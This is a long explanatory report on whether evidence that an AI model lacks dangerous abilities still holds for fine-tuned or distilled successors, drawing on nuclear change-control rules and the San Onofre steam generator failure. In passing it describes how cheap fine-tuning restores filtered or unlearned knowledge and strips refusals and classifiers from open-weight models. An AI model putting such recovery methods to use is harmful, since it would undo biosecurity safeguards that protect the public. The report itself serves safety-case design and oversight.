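# Carrying Inability Credit Across Successive AI Model Versions

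## What inability credit is and why a new model version puts it in doubt

Inability credit is the weight a safety argument gives to evidence that an AI model cannot do some dangerous thing. That evidence comes from studying one particular model. Developers usually change a model before long, and it is often unclear how much of the credit still applies afterward.

Suppose a developer trains a language model on a large body of text from which it has removed the literature on making viruses more dangerous. Biosecurity specialists spend a month trying and failing to get useful help with such work from the model. The developer writes up the result and releases the model. Six weeks later, a customer that makes animal vaccines asks for a version better suited to its field, so the developer trains the model a little further on the customer's laboratory notebooks and a few thousand virology articles.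 The evidence from the original training data and the specialists' tests still holds for the first model, but the customer's version has had further training and nobody has tested it.

### Models, versions and safety cases

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine the text it produces in response to an input. Pretraining sets most of them: the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the training procedure adjusts the weights after each error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, as in the vaccine case. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Much of the training material is then the model's own output, which matters if a developer's safety argument depends on having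 screened the documents. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, and the student can learn things from those outputs that were missing from its own documents.

Each of these procedures yields a new model version, meaning a distinct set of weights. Product names don't reliably identify versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. One name can also cover many sets of weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test report published with the model, distinguishes the final model from "snapshots" at earlier points in training and from a "helpful-only" version that lacks safeguards.

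A safety case is a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For example, "the model cannot do X" is a claim, a set of failed tests is evidence, and the argument explains why failing those tests means the model cannot do X. The method comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a system mostly stays as its engineers built it and the justification largely holds until the next design change. AI systems are less stable, and Lee and colleagues note that fine-tuning, added software and a new context of use can all change a model's risks, and that a company building on someone else's model may get an updated one without notice.

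An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, whose central claim is that the model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives a standard structure for it. A red team, made up of specialists who play the attacker, works out how someone could use the model to cause such harm. The team then designs easier "proxy tasks" such that any model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning aimed at making it succeed. This demanding condition is needed because a model can fail a test it is capable of passing. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, and the strength of an inability argument depends on how well testers do this.

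That structure also requires the model to stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. This is the premise in question for the vaccine company's model. The original model is the *reference version*, the one on which the developer demonstrated the inability in full. The customer's model is a *successor*, a later model for which the developer wants to use the same evidence.

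### Designed and tested inability

Most inability arguments so far rest on test results. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) treats capability evaluations as the typical way to argue inability. These evaluations measure whether and how well a model can do a task. The paper mentions only in a footnote that one could argue from an understanding of the system instead.

The difference between a tested and a designed inability matters a good deal once a model changes. A *tested inability* is one that the developer knows about only because the model failed the tests. A *designed inability* is one that the developer produced on purpose and can explain by how it made the model. The usual method is a data filter, which removes documents on a dangerous subject before training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data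 Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe another method, which confines the dangerous knowledge to a small share of the weights during training so that the developer can remove those weights before release. A third method is unlearning, further training meant to remove knowledge that a model already has, although a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back. A designed inability still needs testing because filters miss things, but the developer has a reason to expect the model to fail the tests, as well as a record of its failures.

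Knowing why a model failed helps the developer judge whether its successor will fail too. A score of zero on fifty virology tasks applies only to one set of weights under one programme of elicitation, and it doesn't show which changes would raise the score. If the developer knows that the model failed because a filter removed relevant training data, they can judge before running any tests whether new training would supply what was removed. A customer's archive of insurance contracts probably wouldn't, but several thousand virology articles may well do so.

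Suppose a bank clerk cannot open the safe because nobody has told him the combination. If he then takes a course in bookkeeping, his manager can assume without checking that he still cannot open it. The manager can no longer assume this if the clerk has spent an afternoon with the manager's private notebook, which may contain the combination, or has become a locksmith skilled enough to open the safe without it.

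The notebook corresponds to the next training run. A filter affects only the documents that pass through it, not what anyone trains the model on afterwards. Given the relevant data, Maiwald and colleagues could restore what their filter had removed from protein models for at most about $80 of computing. The data, computation or money needed to restore an ability is the *recovery cost*, and a developer who has measured it has some idea of how much further training the model can undergo before the ability returns.

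The locksmith stands for general improvement, and a real case comes close to this. Anthropic gave neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor its successor Opus 5 training aimed at cybersecurity, and Quartz (2026) reports that the omission was deliberate. The ability rose even though both versions lacked this training. On a test of finding flaws in open-source software, Opus 5 succeeded 79.4% of the time, almost level with the 80% of Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic rates as stronger in this field. Opus 5 was still weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, succeeding on 4 challenges against 13 for Mythos 5. The missing training may partly explain this gap, or the gap may have other causes. Withholding practice in a skill is a weaker measure than removing the documents that teach it, so the case doesn't show that data filters fail in this way. But it shows that when a successor is more capable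 overall, having made it the same way is an incomplete argument that it still lacks an ability.

### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can credit a new model with an inability that only its predecessor had. The vaccine company's model then ships with a safety case that describes the predecessor, and the people relying on that safety case have no particular reason to recheck it. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model once the mistake is discovered, but nobody can recall copies of published weights.

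The opposite error is to repeat expensive tests that could not have come out differently. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had panels of specialists in biological and chemical defence probe the model for help with weapons. It also ran a 16-hour exercise that paired five PhD-level biologists with experts in language models, on top of the automated tests. A *full retest* of every successor would mean repeating work of this kind for each customer's fine-tuned copy. Few people can do this work, and testing harmless changes leaves them less time to test dangerous ones.

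A little arithmetic relates the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a change has restored the ability, *d* the probability that a full retest would detect this, *H* the harm that detection would prevent and *C* the cost of the retest. The retest is worth running when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*.

If *p* is one in a thousand, *d* is one half and *H* is a billion dollars, a retest is worth up to 500,000 dollars. Nobody knows these numbers with any precision, but the formula separates two situations that look alike from outside. A retest may be pointless because the new training had nothing to do with the subject, so *p* is close to zero, which is a reason to carry the credit over. It may also be pointless because the tests are so weak that even a dangerous model would fail them. In that case *d* is close to zero, and there is reason to doubt that the reference version ever earned the credit.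 A designed inability is useful in practice because it gives the developer some basis for estimating *p*, which a test score alone hardly does.

Developers already make such judgements. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 allows the company to skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the state of the art, because the results would be unlikely to change the assessment. These trials measure how much better people do a dangerous task with the model's help. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic carried inability credit from one set of weights to a closely related one. Participants in the human-run exercises generally worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and Anthropic applied the findings to the finished model on the grounds that similar weaknesses were easy to observe there. It conceded that the substitution modestly lowered its confidence.

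### Where designed inability matters in 2026

Designed inability matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer that runs its own model can place a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous requests, between the model and its users. But anyone with the weights can delete the classifier and use cheap fine-tuning to remove a trained habit of refusing. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore starts from the requirement that any limit on an open-weight model's knowledge must survive fine-tuning after release. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports on real counterparts to the model in the opening case. These open-weight language models were trained on data without dual-use biology texts and resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning.

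Specialised biological models are the clearest current use. Maiwald and colleagues call data filtering the safeguard of choice for them. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Filtering suits narrow models because it does little harm to their other abilities. In the experiments of Maiwald and colleagues, removing viral proteins left performance on other proteins largely intact. These models are also small by the standards of the leading laboratories, which makes them easy to modify and pass on, so they are likely to have many successors whose makers never speak to the original developer. Other researchers have already fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded viral genomes and improved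 some of its dual-use abilities.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and that later ones could not, because capabilities would cross the dangerous thresholds. For general frontier models, this has largely happened with help on known biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having that ability, while admitting that it is hard to be sure, and bases its low estimate of the risk on real-time classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, plans for the same kinds of protection, none of which removes the ability from the model. The company does filter its training data, but its argument about known weapons doesn't depend on that. It also has a commercial reason to keep the knowledge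 in its models, because it offers Mythos to approved biomedical and cybersecurity organisations, and a model without that knowledge would be less useful to them.

In 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it was. A developer that assumes a model has an ability claims no inability credit, so it has none to carry over. In 2026, OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level it calls Critical in cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026).

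There are partial exceptions. According to ITPro, Anthropic said on its blog that it had experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. Less capable general models keep some inability credit. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, though it was less certain about people with existing expertise.

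Even the strongest models still get credit for one tested inability. Anthropic holds that they cannot replace the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop *novel* biological or chemical weapons. For Mythos 5.1, it based this conclusion on observed weaknesses, such as a shortage of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion partly because the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several of its weaknesses. Those weaknesses were not designed, so nobody can say which improvement in training will remove them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the next model, Mythos 5.2, also fell short of the threshold, but asked what score would have crossed it and doubted that the method would catch the crossing in advance. MCNAIR, which reviewed the Mythos 5.1 finding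 from outside, urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments. Several modest differences can add up to a large one, and comparing each version only with its neighbour is a poor way to detect this.

### What a decision-maker has to settle

Anyone deciding whether a successor may use the reference version's evidence has to answer the following questions in order, because each answer narrows what the next one has to cover.

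1. Does the safety argument rest on an inability at all? If the developer assumes that the ability is present and guards it, the thing to check on the successor is the safeguards.
2. What did the developer show about the reference version, how hard did the testers try to prove it wrong, and what explains the result?
3. What kind of change produced the successor: further training of the same weights, a fresh training run with the same data filter, or distillation from another model?
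4. Which smaller set of tests would reveal the ability if the change had restored it?
5. Who may decide that the answers are good enough? United States nuclear regulation has a rule for this, 10 CFR 50.59, which separates the plant changes an operator may make alone from those that need the regulator's approval.
6. When one reference version has many successors, some of them successors of successors, how far does the credit extend before a model needs a full retest of its own?

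## How nuclear plants decide which changes need the regulator's approval

An American nuclear power plant gets its operating licence based on analyses of a particular design. Over the decades it runs, its operator replaces pumps, rewrites procedures and installs new control systems. Reviewing every change would take up most of the time of the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but if operators never had to ask permission, the analyses behind the licence would soon no longer describe the plant. Since 1962, 10 CFR 50.59 (section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations) has determined when an operator needs prior approval, meaning permission before making a change.

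Operators judge each change against the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses that justify its licence. Under the current rule, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), the report includes any revisions that earlier changes have made necessary, even if the operator has not yet sent them to the NRC. An operator therefore compares a proposed pump with the plant as it is today rather than the plant the NRC first licensed.

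Operators use 10 CFR 50.59 to determine whether a change needs the regulator's approval, not whether it is safe. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), the industry's manual for applying the rule, an operator first establishes that the change is safe through ordinary engineering work, which is governed by a separate regulation on design control. The operator then applies 10 CFR 50.59. A safe change can therefore still need approval, and an operator can complete every step of the rule with a faulty design.

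The institute is the nuclear industry's policy body, and its manual is usually called NEI 96-07. The institute sent the NRC a final draft in February 2000, and the NRC endorsed a revised version that November in its *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2000), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.187. An operator must still check that the manual's examples fit its own plant, and it may use other methods if the NRC finds them acceptable.

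### From a proposed change to a written record

Suppose an operator wants to replace a cooling pump with a newer model. It first checks whether 10 CFR 50.59 applies. For some changes, such as those to emergency plans and quality assurance programmes, the operator follows more specific regulations instead. Maintenance is also outside the rule. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) gives inspectors a simple test for maintenance, which is whether the plant returns to the same configuration afterwards. Installing a different pump is therefore a change, whereas taking the old one apart and putting it back would be maintenance. If the new pump would require different technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence, the operator needs a licence amendment and can skip the remaining steps.

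The operator then screens the change by checking whether it affects a design function (a job that the plant's design relies on equipment to do), how staff perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant will perform it. The operator must do a full evaluation unless it can conclude that the change has no effect or only a beneficial one.

An operator screening a change has to consider its indirect effects. A safety analysis report might never mention the bearings inside a pump, but it will give the flow that the pump has to deliver. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which announced the present version of the rule, explains that an operator changing the bearings must still consider whether the pump will deliver that flow. The NRC also warned its inspectors that an operator who only searches the report for a component's name could miss indirect effects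 on other equipment.

Nearly all changes stop at screening. American operators perform about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor per year, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). That is about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year across the country.

In the evaluation, the operator checks the change against eight criteria and needs the NRC's approval if the change meets any of them. If it meets none, the operator writes down why and makes the change. The NRC does not accept a checklist as a written evaluation. The evaluation must contain enough reasoning for an independent reviewer to follow it without consulting its author, although it can be short for a minor change. The operator keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief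 description of each evaluated change and a summary of the evaluation.

That report omits the changes that the operator screened out. The NRC finds mistakes in those mainly through inspections. Under the procedure in force in 2009, inspectors visited every three years and looked at 6 to 12 evaluations and 12 to 25 screened-out changes. Each reactor had well over a thousand screenings in the same period, so for the great majority of changes, only the operator's own staff check the decision.

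### The eight criteria

An operator must obtain a licence amendment before making a change that would do any of the following:

1. make an accident that the safety analysis report already covers more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment that the report already covers more than minimally more likely;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the radiation dose from an accident that the report already covers;
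4. cause more than a minimal increase in the radiation dose from a malfunction that the report already covers;
5. create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any in the report;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction of important safety equipment with a different result from any in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, which in a power reactor are the metal cladding of the fuel, the reactor's cooling circuit and the containment building;
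8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes and that supports the plant's design or its safety analyses.

A change needs the regulator's approval if it meets any one of the criteria, so an operator cannot argue that making an accident less harmful offsets making it more frequent. Nor can the operator offset a risky change with an unrelated cautious one. It may evaluate changes together only if they are linked, as when a bigger pump needs more cooling water.

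An amendment also brings in people who would otherwise have no part in the decision. The NRC publishes a notice of the application, members of the public can request a hearing, and NRC staff write a safety evaluation explaining why they approve or refuse it.

For most of the criteria, the operator works out whether the change worsens a number for an accident, malfunction or limit that the report already addresses. The operator uses the criteria on different accidents, different results and changed methods to check whether the old analysis still covers the plant at all. These are the most useful criteria for inability credit, where the worry is that a successor can do something nobody tested the reference version for, or that the developer has since changed the test.

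An *accident of a different type* has to be about as likely as the accidents already in the plant's report. An accident that would take several independent failures does not count, and neither does a new cause of a familiar accident. If the report already analyses the break of a large pipe, the break of a smaller pipe in the same area does not count either. The Nuclear Energy Institute gave the simultaneous rupture of several steam generator tubes as an example of what could count. Engineers had studied this scenario extensively, but a plant's report might leave it out because it was so improbable. A change that made it credible could create an accident of a different type.

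For a *malfunction with a different result*, only the outcome matters. A new pump may fail in a way the old one could not, but the result is the same if the report already covers what happens when the pump stops. A fault in a new vent line on the outlet of an emergency cooling pump could have a different result, because it could let pockets of gas or vapour form and stop the system from working properly, and the report may not cover anything similar.

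An obvious way to abuse this criterion is to claim that no result can differ from the earlier analysis if there was no earlier analysis. The institute later came close to this in a draft appendix to its manual, under which a result could count as different only if a safety analysis had evaluated it. The NRC agreed with a public comment that the draft was wrong, and added an exception to its own guidance stating that the lack of an earlier analysis is not an adequate answer.

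The criterion on *methods of evaluation* closes a different loophole. The NRC reasoned that without it, an operator could revise its analysis, put the new version in the safety analysis report, and later make a change that passes under the new analysis but would have failed under the old one. The rule therefore lets operators change a method without approval in only two ways. They may alter part of a method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", or they may switch to another method that the NRC has approved for the intended application.

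A revised method of calculation is "conservative" if its result is closer to the limit than the established method's result for the same plant, because this leaves the operator less room for later changes. Suppose the limit on some dose is 300 units and the established method predicts 50. A revised method that predicts 60 is conservative, while one that predicts 40 is not, because it gives the operator more room even though the plant hasn't changed. The operator may use the method that predicts 40 without approval only if the difference falls within the normal error of such calculations and is not relied on to show that the plant meets its limits.

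### What counts as a minimal increase

Before the 1999 revision, an operator needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change involved one if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased", if a different type of accident or malfunction "may be created", or if it reduced a "margin of safety". Taken literally, the first criterion covers almost every change, because one can rarely rule out that a change to a complicated machine will make some failure more likely.

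The industry's guidance interpreted the rule loosely, letting operators disregard an increase too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimate. The NRC (1997) considered the process in the original 1989 guidance generally sound but could not endorse it, because parts of it, including its treatment of increases, did not match the wording of the rule. Many operators based their procedures on the guidance anyway.

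This arrangement stopped working after events at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. Its operator, Northeast Utilities, routinely moved the whole core of Unit 1 into the spent fuel pool during refuelling, although the safety analysis report treated moving about a third of the core as the normal case. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, fought to have the practice recognised as a safety issue. By the spring of 1996 all three of the site's reactors were out of service, and Unit 1 never ran again. The NRC began to check more closely whether other plants matched their own safety reports, and it could no longer put off resolving its disagreement with the industry over 10 CFR 50.59.

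A scandal about unreviewed changes led to a rule that lets operators make more changes without review, because the old wording, applied strictly, caught many changes that did not matter. The NRC concluded that strict interpretation had placed a significant burden on the industry with no clear benefit to safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute added that operators had abandoned some beneficial changes rather than take them through the amendment process. One would expect this complaint from the industry, but the problem is real, since a plant can be less safe because improving it takes too much paperwork.

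The 1999 revision replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase". The NRC defended this by pointing to how it had originally licensed the plants. Its reviewers had mostly sorted accidents into broad frequency bands, such as those expected about once a year and those not expected in the life of the plant, and had set cautious limits for radiation doses. A very small change in frequency or dose could not have altered their decision. The agency also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", because people confused the need for a review with a finding that something was unsafe. It replaced "margin of safety", which the rule had never defined, with criteria on barrier limits and methods of evaluation.

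Operators may judge whether an increase is "minimal" without calculating it. For those that do calculate it, the institute's February 2000 draft gives three thresholds. The frequency of an accident may rise by up to 10%, or by more if it stays below one in a million or a threshold specific to the plant. The likelihood of a malfunction may rise by up to a factor of two. The dose from an accident may rise by up to 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit.

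The allowance for doubling the likelihood of a malfunction is meant for single components. If a change doubled the chance that a plant's whole emergency power system would fail, the frequency of a complete loss of power would probably rise by more than 10%, and the operator would need approval for that reason instead.

The dose threshold is easiest to see as a formula. Let *D* be the calculated dose before the change, *D′* the dose after it, *L* the regulatory limit, and *G* the guideline that NRC reviewers use for the particular accident, which can be well below the limit. The increase is minimal if

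*D′* − *D* ≤ 0.1 × (*L* − *D*) and *D′* ≤ *G*.

In one NRC example, the calculated thyroid dose to a person at the edge of the site after a fuel-handling accident is 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose). The limit is 300 rem and the guideline is 75 rem. The operator may add up to 25 rem, a tenth of the 250 rem remaining below the limit. A change that raises the dose to 70 rem adds 20 rem and stays under the guideline, so the operator may make it without approval.

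If the same accident at another plant would give a dose of 25 rem, a change that raised it to 65 would need approval, because the increase of 40 rem is more than the permitted 27.5. This is true even though the dose would still be lower than at the first plant. The need for review depends on how far the change departs from the analysis the NRC has already accepted, rather than on the absolute level of danger.

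The allowance shrinks as a plant approaches the limit. If the calculated dose to control room staff is 4 rem against a limit of 5, a change may add only 0.1 rem without approval. Each change sets a new starting point for the next, so small increases can add up. The limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive material have no such allowance. An operator needs approval to alter one of those limits, even to make it stricter, because the NRC regards any such alteration as a fundamental change to the design.

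### The steam generators at San Onofre

The best-known failure involving 10 CFR 50.59 took place at the San Onofre plant in southern California. Units 2 and 3 each had two steam generators, vessels in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them. The tubes are also part of the barrier between the reactor's radioactive water and the outside world. By the early 2000s the steam generators were wearing out, so the operator, Southern California Edison, hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build four replacements. Edison expected the project to cost about $680 million.

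Edison told the NRC in June 2006 that it intended to replace the steam generators under 10 CFR 50.59. This was normal practice. The NRC Office of the Inspector General counted 53 plants that had done this since 1989, against 6 replacements that followed a licence amendment. Edison also told the NRC about the design differences, which it listed as improvements. The new vessels had the same height and upper diameter as before, and the reactors would produce no more power. But each new vessel had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, weighed 23.6 tons more, and had a larger surface for transferring heat. The tubes were made of a different alloy, and the bars that held them against vibration had been redesigned.

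In its screening, Edison in effect treated the new machines as like-for-like replacements. It sent only three items on for full evaluation, all changes in methods of analysis: a different computer program for calculating stresses, a different basis for the earthquake analysis of the reactor's internal parts, and a new way to evaluate the thinning of tube walls. It marked the first seven criteria "N/A" because they apply to physical changes, and answered "no" to the one on methods. Edison did need amendments for two narrower matters, the technical specifications on inspecting and repairing tubes and those on peak pressure in the containment building after an accident. It concluded that it could make the rest of the replacement without the regulator's approval.

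An NRC team reviewed this paperwork in the late summer of 2009, just before installation began on Unit 2, and reported no problems. The team had three members, one of whom was still qualifying as an inspector, and the steam generators were one of 35 items in its sample. The inspector responsible for them was on about his second inspection of this kind and spent two or three days on them. He later said he had searched the safety analysis report for the words "steam generator" and read the relevant passages. This was diligent, but it was not designed to find what the report left out.

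On 31 January 2012, about a year after Unit 3 began running with its new steam generators, one of them started to leak and the operators shut the reactor down. The radioactive release was tiny, and Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. The damage to the steam generators was more serious. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) describes significant wear in more than 100 Unit 3 tubes that had been rubbing against one another. Eight tubes failed pressure tests, so they could have failed in some accidents. At Unit 2, already shut down for refuelling, two tubes had worn against each other in the same way. Workers there had to plug six tubes and plugged another 186 as a precaution.

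The tubes had worn because of fluid-elastic instability. Above a certain flow speed, the water and steam moving past a tube put more energy into its vibration than the tube and its supports can absorb, so the vibration grows. A design error had made flow conditions inside the new steam generators more severe than their designers expected. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, the NRC blamed the vibration on modifications to the design. If so, the problem came from physical differences that Edison had not evaluated, rather than from the methods it had evaluated.

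The failed pressure tests recall the institute's example from 2000, in which a change makes the rupture of several tubes at once a credible accident. After Edison's change, eight tubes in one reactor were too weak for some accident conditions, but in its evaluation Edison had written "N/A" next to the criterion on accidents of a different type. This does not show that anyone at Edison answered dishonestly, because as far as its engineers knew, the new tubes were better than the old ones.

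In October 2012 Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days and then inspect the tubes again. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had petitioned the NRC to require a licence amendment for the replacement. On 13 May 2013 a panel of the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board ruled that the agency's process for deciding on the restart amounted to a licence amendment. The ruling concerned the restart and not the original replacement, although people sometimes remember it as a finding that Edison had misused 10 CFR 50.59. Edison announced on 7 June that it would close both reactors permanently, and the NRC's commissioners later vacated the ruling because there was nothing left to decide.

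### Who was at fault, and whether a review would have helped

Edison had several points in its favour. It had announced the replacement and its main features years in advance, and the NRC found in 2012 that it had supplied all the information about the design changes that the regulations required. It had also run sample problems through both the old and new stress programs, and the results agreed with each other and with theoretical solutions to within 1%.

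The NRC's Office of the Inspector General, which investigates the agency from within, was less satisfied. It compared Edison's screening with the safety analysis report and found at least 14 changes in methods of evaluation that the screening did not list. It also found that Edison had given new values for major design parameters without making clear whether they were features of the plant, and so subject to the first seven criteria, or parts of a method. Because of these gaps, the office saw "no assurance" that the NRC had been right in 2009 to accept that Edison did not need an amendment. The office did not find that Edison needed one, and the acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he could not tell either way.

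The stress program shows how much can depend on how a change is classified. Edison had treated the switch as an alteration to part of a method, which is acceptable if the results are essentially the same. NRC inspectors decided that it was a switch to another method, so it mattered whether the NRC had approved the new program for this use. They recorded a minor violation and closed the matter because the agency had accepted the program at other plants in "similar" applications. The Inspector General's office pointed out that the rule requires approval for the "intended" application. Nobody suggested that the program had caused the leak, but the NRC read its own rule loosely while checking whether Edison had done so.

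The office also criticised the team the NRC sent after the leak for never documenting whether Edison had needed an amendment. The team has some defence, because the NRC stated in the team's report that judging compliance was not such a team's job. Dapas and colleagues, writing as senior NRC managers, went further and maintained that the team and its follow-up inspections had found Edison's conclusion consistent with the rule.

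Their main defence was that the dispute over 10 CFR 50.59 was tangential to the leak. The error arose during design and nobody recognised it, so Edison's evaluation could not have included it, however carefully written. The error should have been caught under the regulation on design control, and the NRC cited Edison under that regulation for failing to verify that the design was adequate. They concluded that 10 CFR 50.59 needed no amendment, even for large and complicated replacements, and proposed better guidance and training.

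This is a fair defence of the rule's wording, because an operator that believes its analysis will rely on it to answer the criteria, whatever they are. But prior approval might still have helped, because an application for an amendment would have put the design in front of engineers who had no part in producing it.

The evidence that the NRC would have caught the error is thin and consists mainly of one man's opinion. A former deputy administrator of the NRC region responsible for San Onofre told the Inspector General's office that the design was fundamentally flawed, that the NRC would not have approved it, and that Edison should have applied for an amendment. He knew the plant and the agency well, but he was speaking after the tubes had failed, when the flaw was easier to see.

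The reviewers might well have found the error if they had calculated the flow conditions themselves. They would probably have missed it if they had accepted the manufacturer's flow conditions and checked only the rest of the analysis, which followed correctly from them. The NRC had people who could do the calculation. Its team identified the modelling of heat and flow as the probable cause within six months of the leak, although it had the worn tubes to guide it. A public notice would also have given opponents of the plant a chance to request a hearing and bring their own experts. Prior approval would therefore have given the NRC a real chance of catching the fault, but nothing in the record shows that the NRC would have been likely to catch it.

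The NRC's managers seem to have accepted part of this. They left the rule alone but began changing inspection procedures to flag major modifications that technical experts might need to examine before the plant restarts. Specialists would then look at an unusual design early, without an amendment being required. The weakness at San Onofre in 2009 was partly that generalists with only a few days had checked whether the paperwork reached the right conclusion, when it would have been more useful to check a calculation behind it.

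The Inspector General's office also found a problem with the safety analysis reports that operators use in every evaluation. According to the same former official, Edison had made many changes to the original steam generators over some 25 years without adding them to its report. The NRC is supposed to review each operator's updates to the report within 90 days. The office examined the 21 most recent updates handled by two of the agency's branches and found that staff had reviewed 5 on time and had taken more than a year to review 9. Two of the managers responsible called the work a low priority. All eight criteria depend on comparing the proposed plant with the one in the report, so an operator whose report is out of date can answer every one carefully and still compare its new equipment with an outdated description of the plant.

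## Recording what was shown about the first version

A developer that wants to carry inability credit over to a successor needs a written record of what it showed about the reference version, as a counterpart to the safety analysis report. Public records of this kind are rare. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared in 2025, several large developers had mentioned filtering their training data for safety, but according to the paper, none had said precisely what they removed, how much of it there was, how they removed it or how they checked the result. An outsider could not tell from such statements whether a later model had gone through the same filter.

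Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases do not specify how recent, reproducible or independent their evidence is. They want every safety case to state which changes require new validation.

### What the record has to contain

For a claimed inability, a usable record has seven entries:

1. The ability that the developer says the model lacks, in terms narrow enough to test. "Cannot answer specialist questions about modifying viruses" is testable, while "is safe for biology" is not.
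2. The mechanism, meaning what the developer did that explains the lack.
3. The training data and the exact version of the filter.
4. The tests and the elicitation behind them and, for comparison, the scores of a similar model that has the ability.
5. The recovery cost, or the most that testers spent without bringing the ability back.
6. The tools and access that the testers assumed, such as web search, documents in the prompt or the freedom to change the weights.
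7. The conditions under which the claim lapses.

The last entry mostly follows from the others. If the testers gave the model no search tool, the claim lapses when someone adds one. If the explanation for the inability is that the model never saw certain documents, the claim lapses when someone trains the model on them.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish limits inside a model from limits that its surroundings impose, such as a block on certain tools. A successor may inherit a limit in the weights, but someone has to set up a block again for every new product. If a record mixes the two, a successor will get credit for a block that nobody has installed.

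### How the developer removed the ability

With data filtering, the developer can write that the model never trained on the documents that teach the ability. Anyone with the filter and the data can check this without running the model. The claim is wrong for any document the filter missed, so the developer has to describe the filter closely, including its threshold. In *Deep Ignorance*, the same classifier removed about 5% of the documents in the final phase of training at one threshold and about 2% at another, so naming the classifier alone would not distinguish the two models.

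The size of the pieces a filter removes also matters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Filtering whole documents either leaves such phrases in or removes a lot of harmless text with them. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens (words and word fragments) to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For a model trained on document-filtered data, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

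A developer can remove tokens from the training data in two ways, and a record should specify which one was used. The first replaces the token with a placeholder. The second leaves the token in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it, so the model may still learn something about the token from its context.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic technique for confining dangerous knowledge to removable weights. After each prediction, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which determines how much each weight should change. Gradient routing blocks parts of this gradient depending on the text, so a passage on virology, for example, changes mainly the weights set aside for that subject.

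Developers rarely manage to label all the relevant text, and confinement handles incomplete labels better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights are useful for a subject, the model tends to use them for unlabelled text on that subject too, so further learning also collects there. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed only 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "genome". They then deleted the reserved weights, repaired the general damage with a little ordinary training, and retrained the model on two documents from a collection of hazardous biology papers. Its prediction error on that collection was still 0.18 above the starting level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary web text. The difference remained when they excluded the 20 routed items from the calculation, so the deletion had removed more than those words. However,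 retraining on two documents is a very light attempt at recovery.

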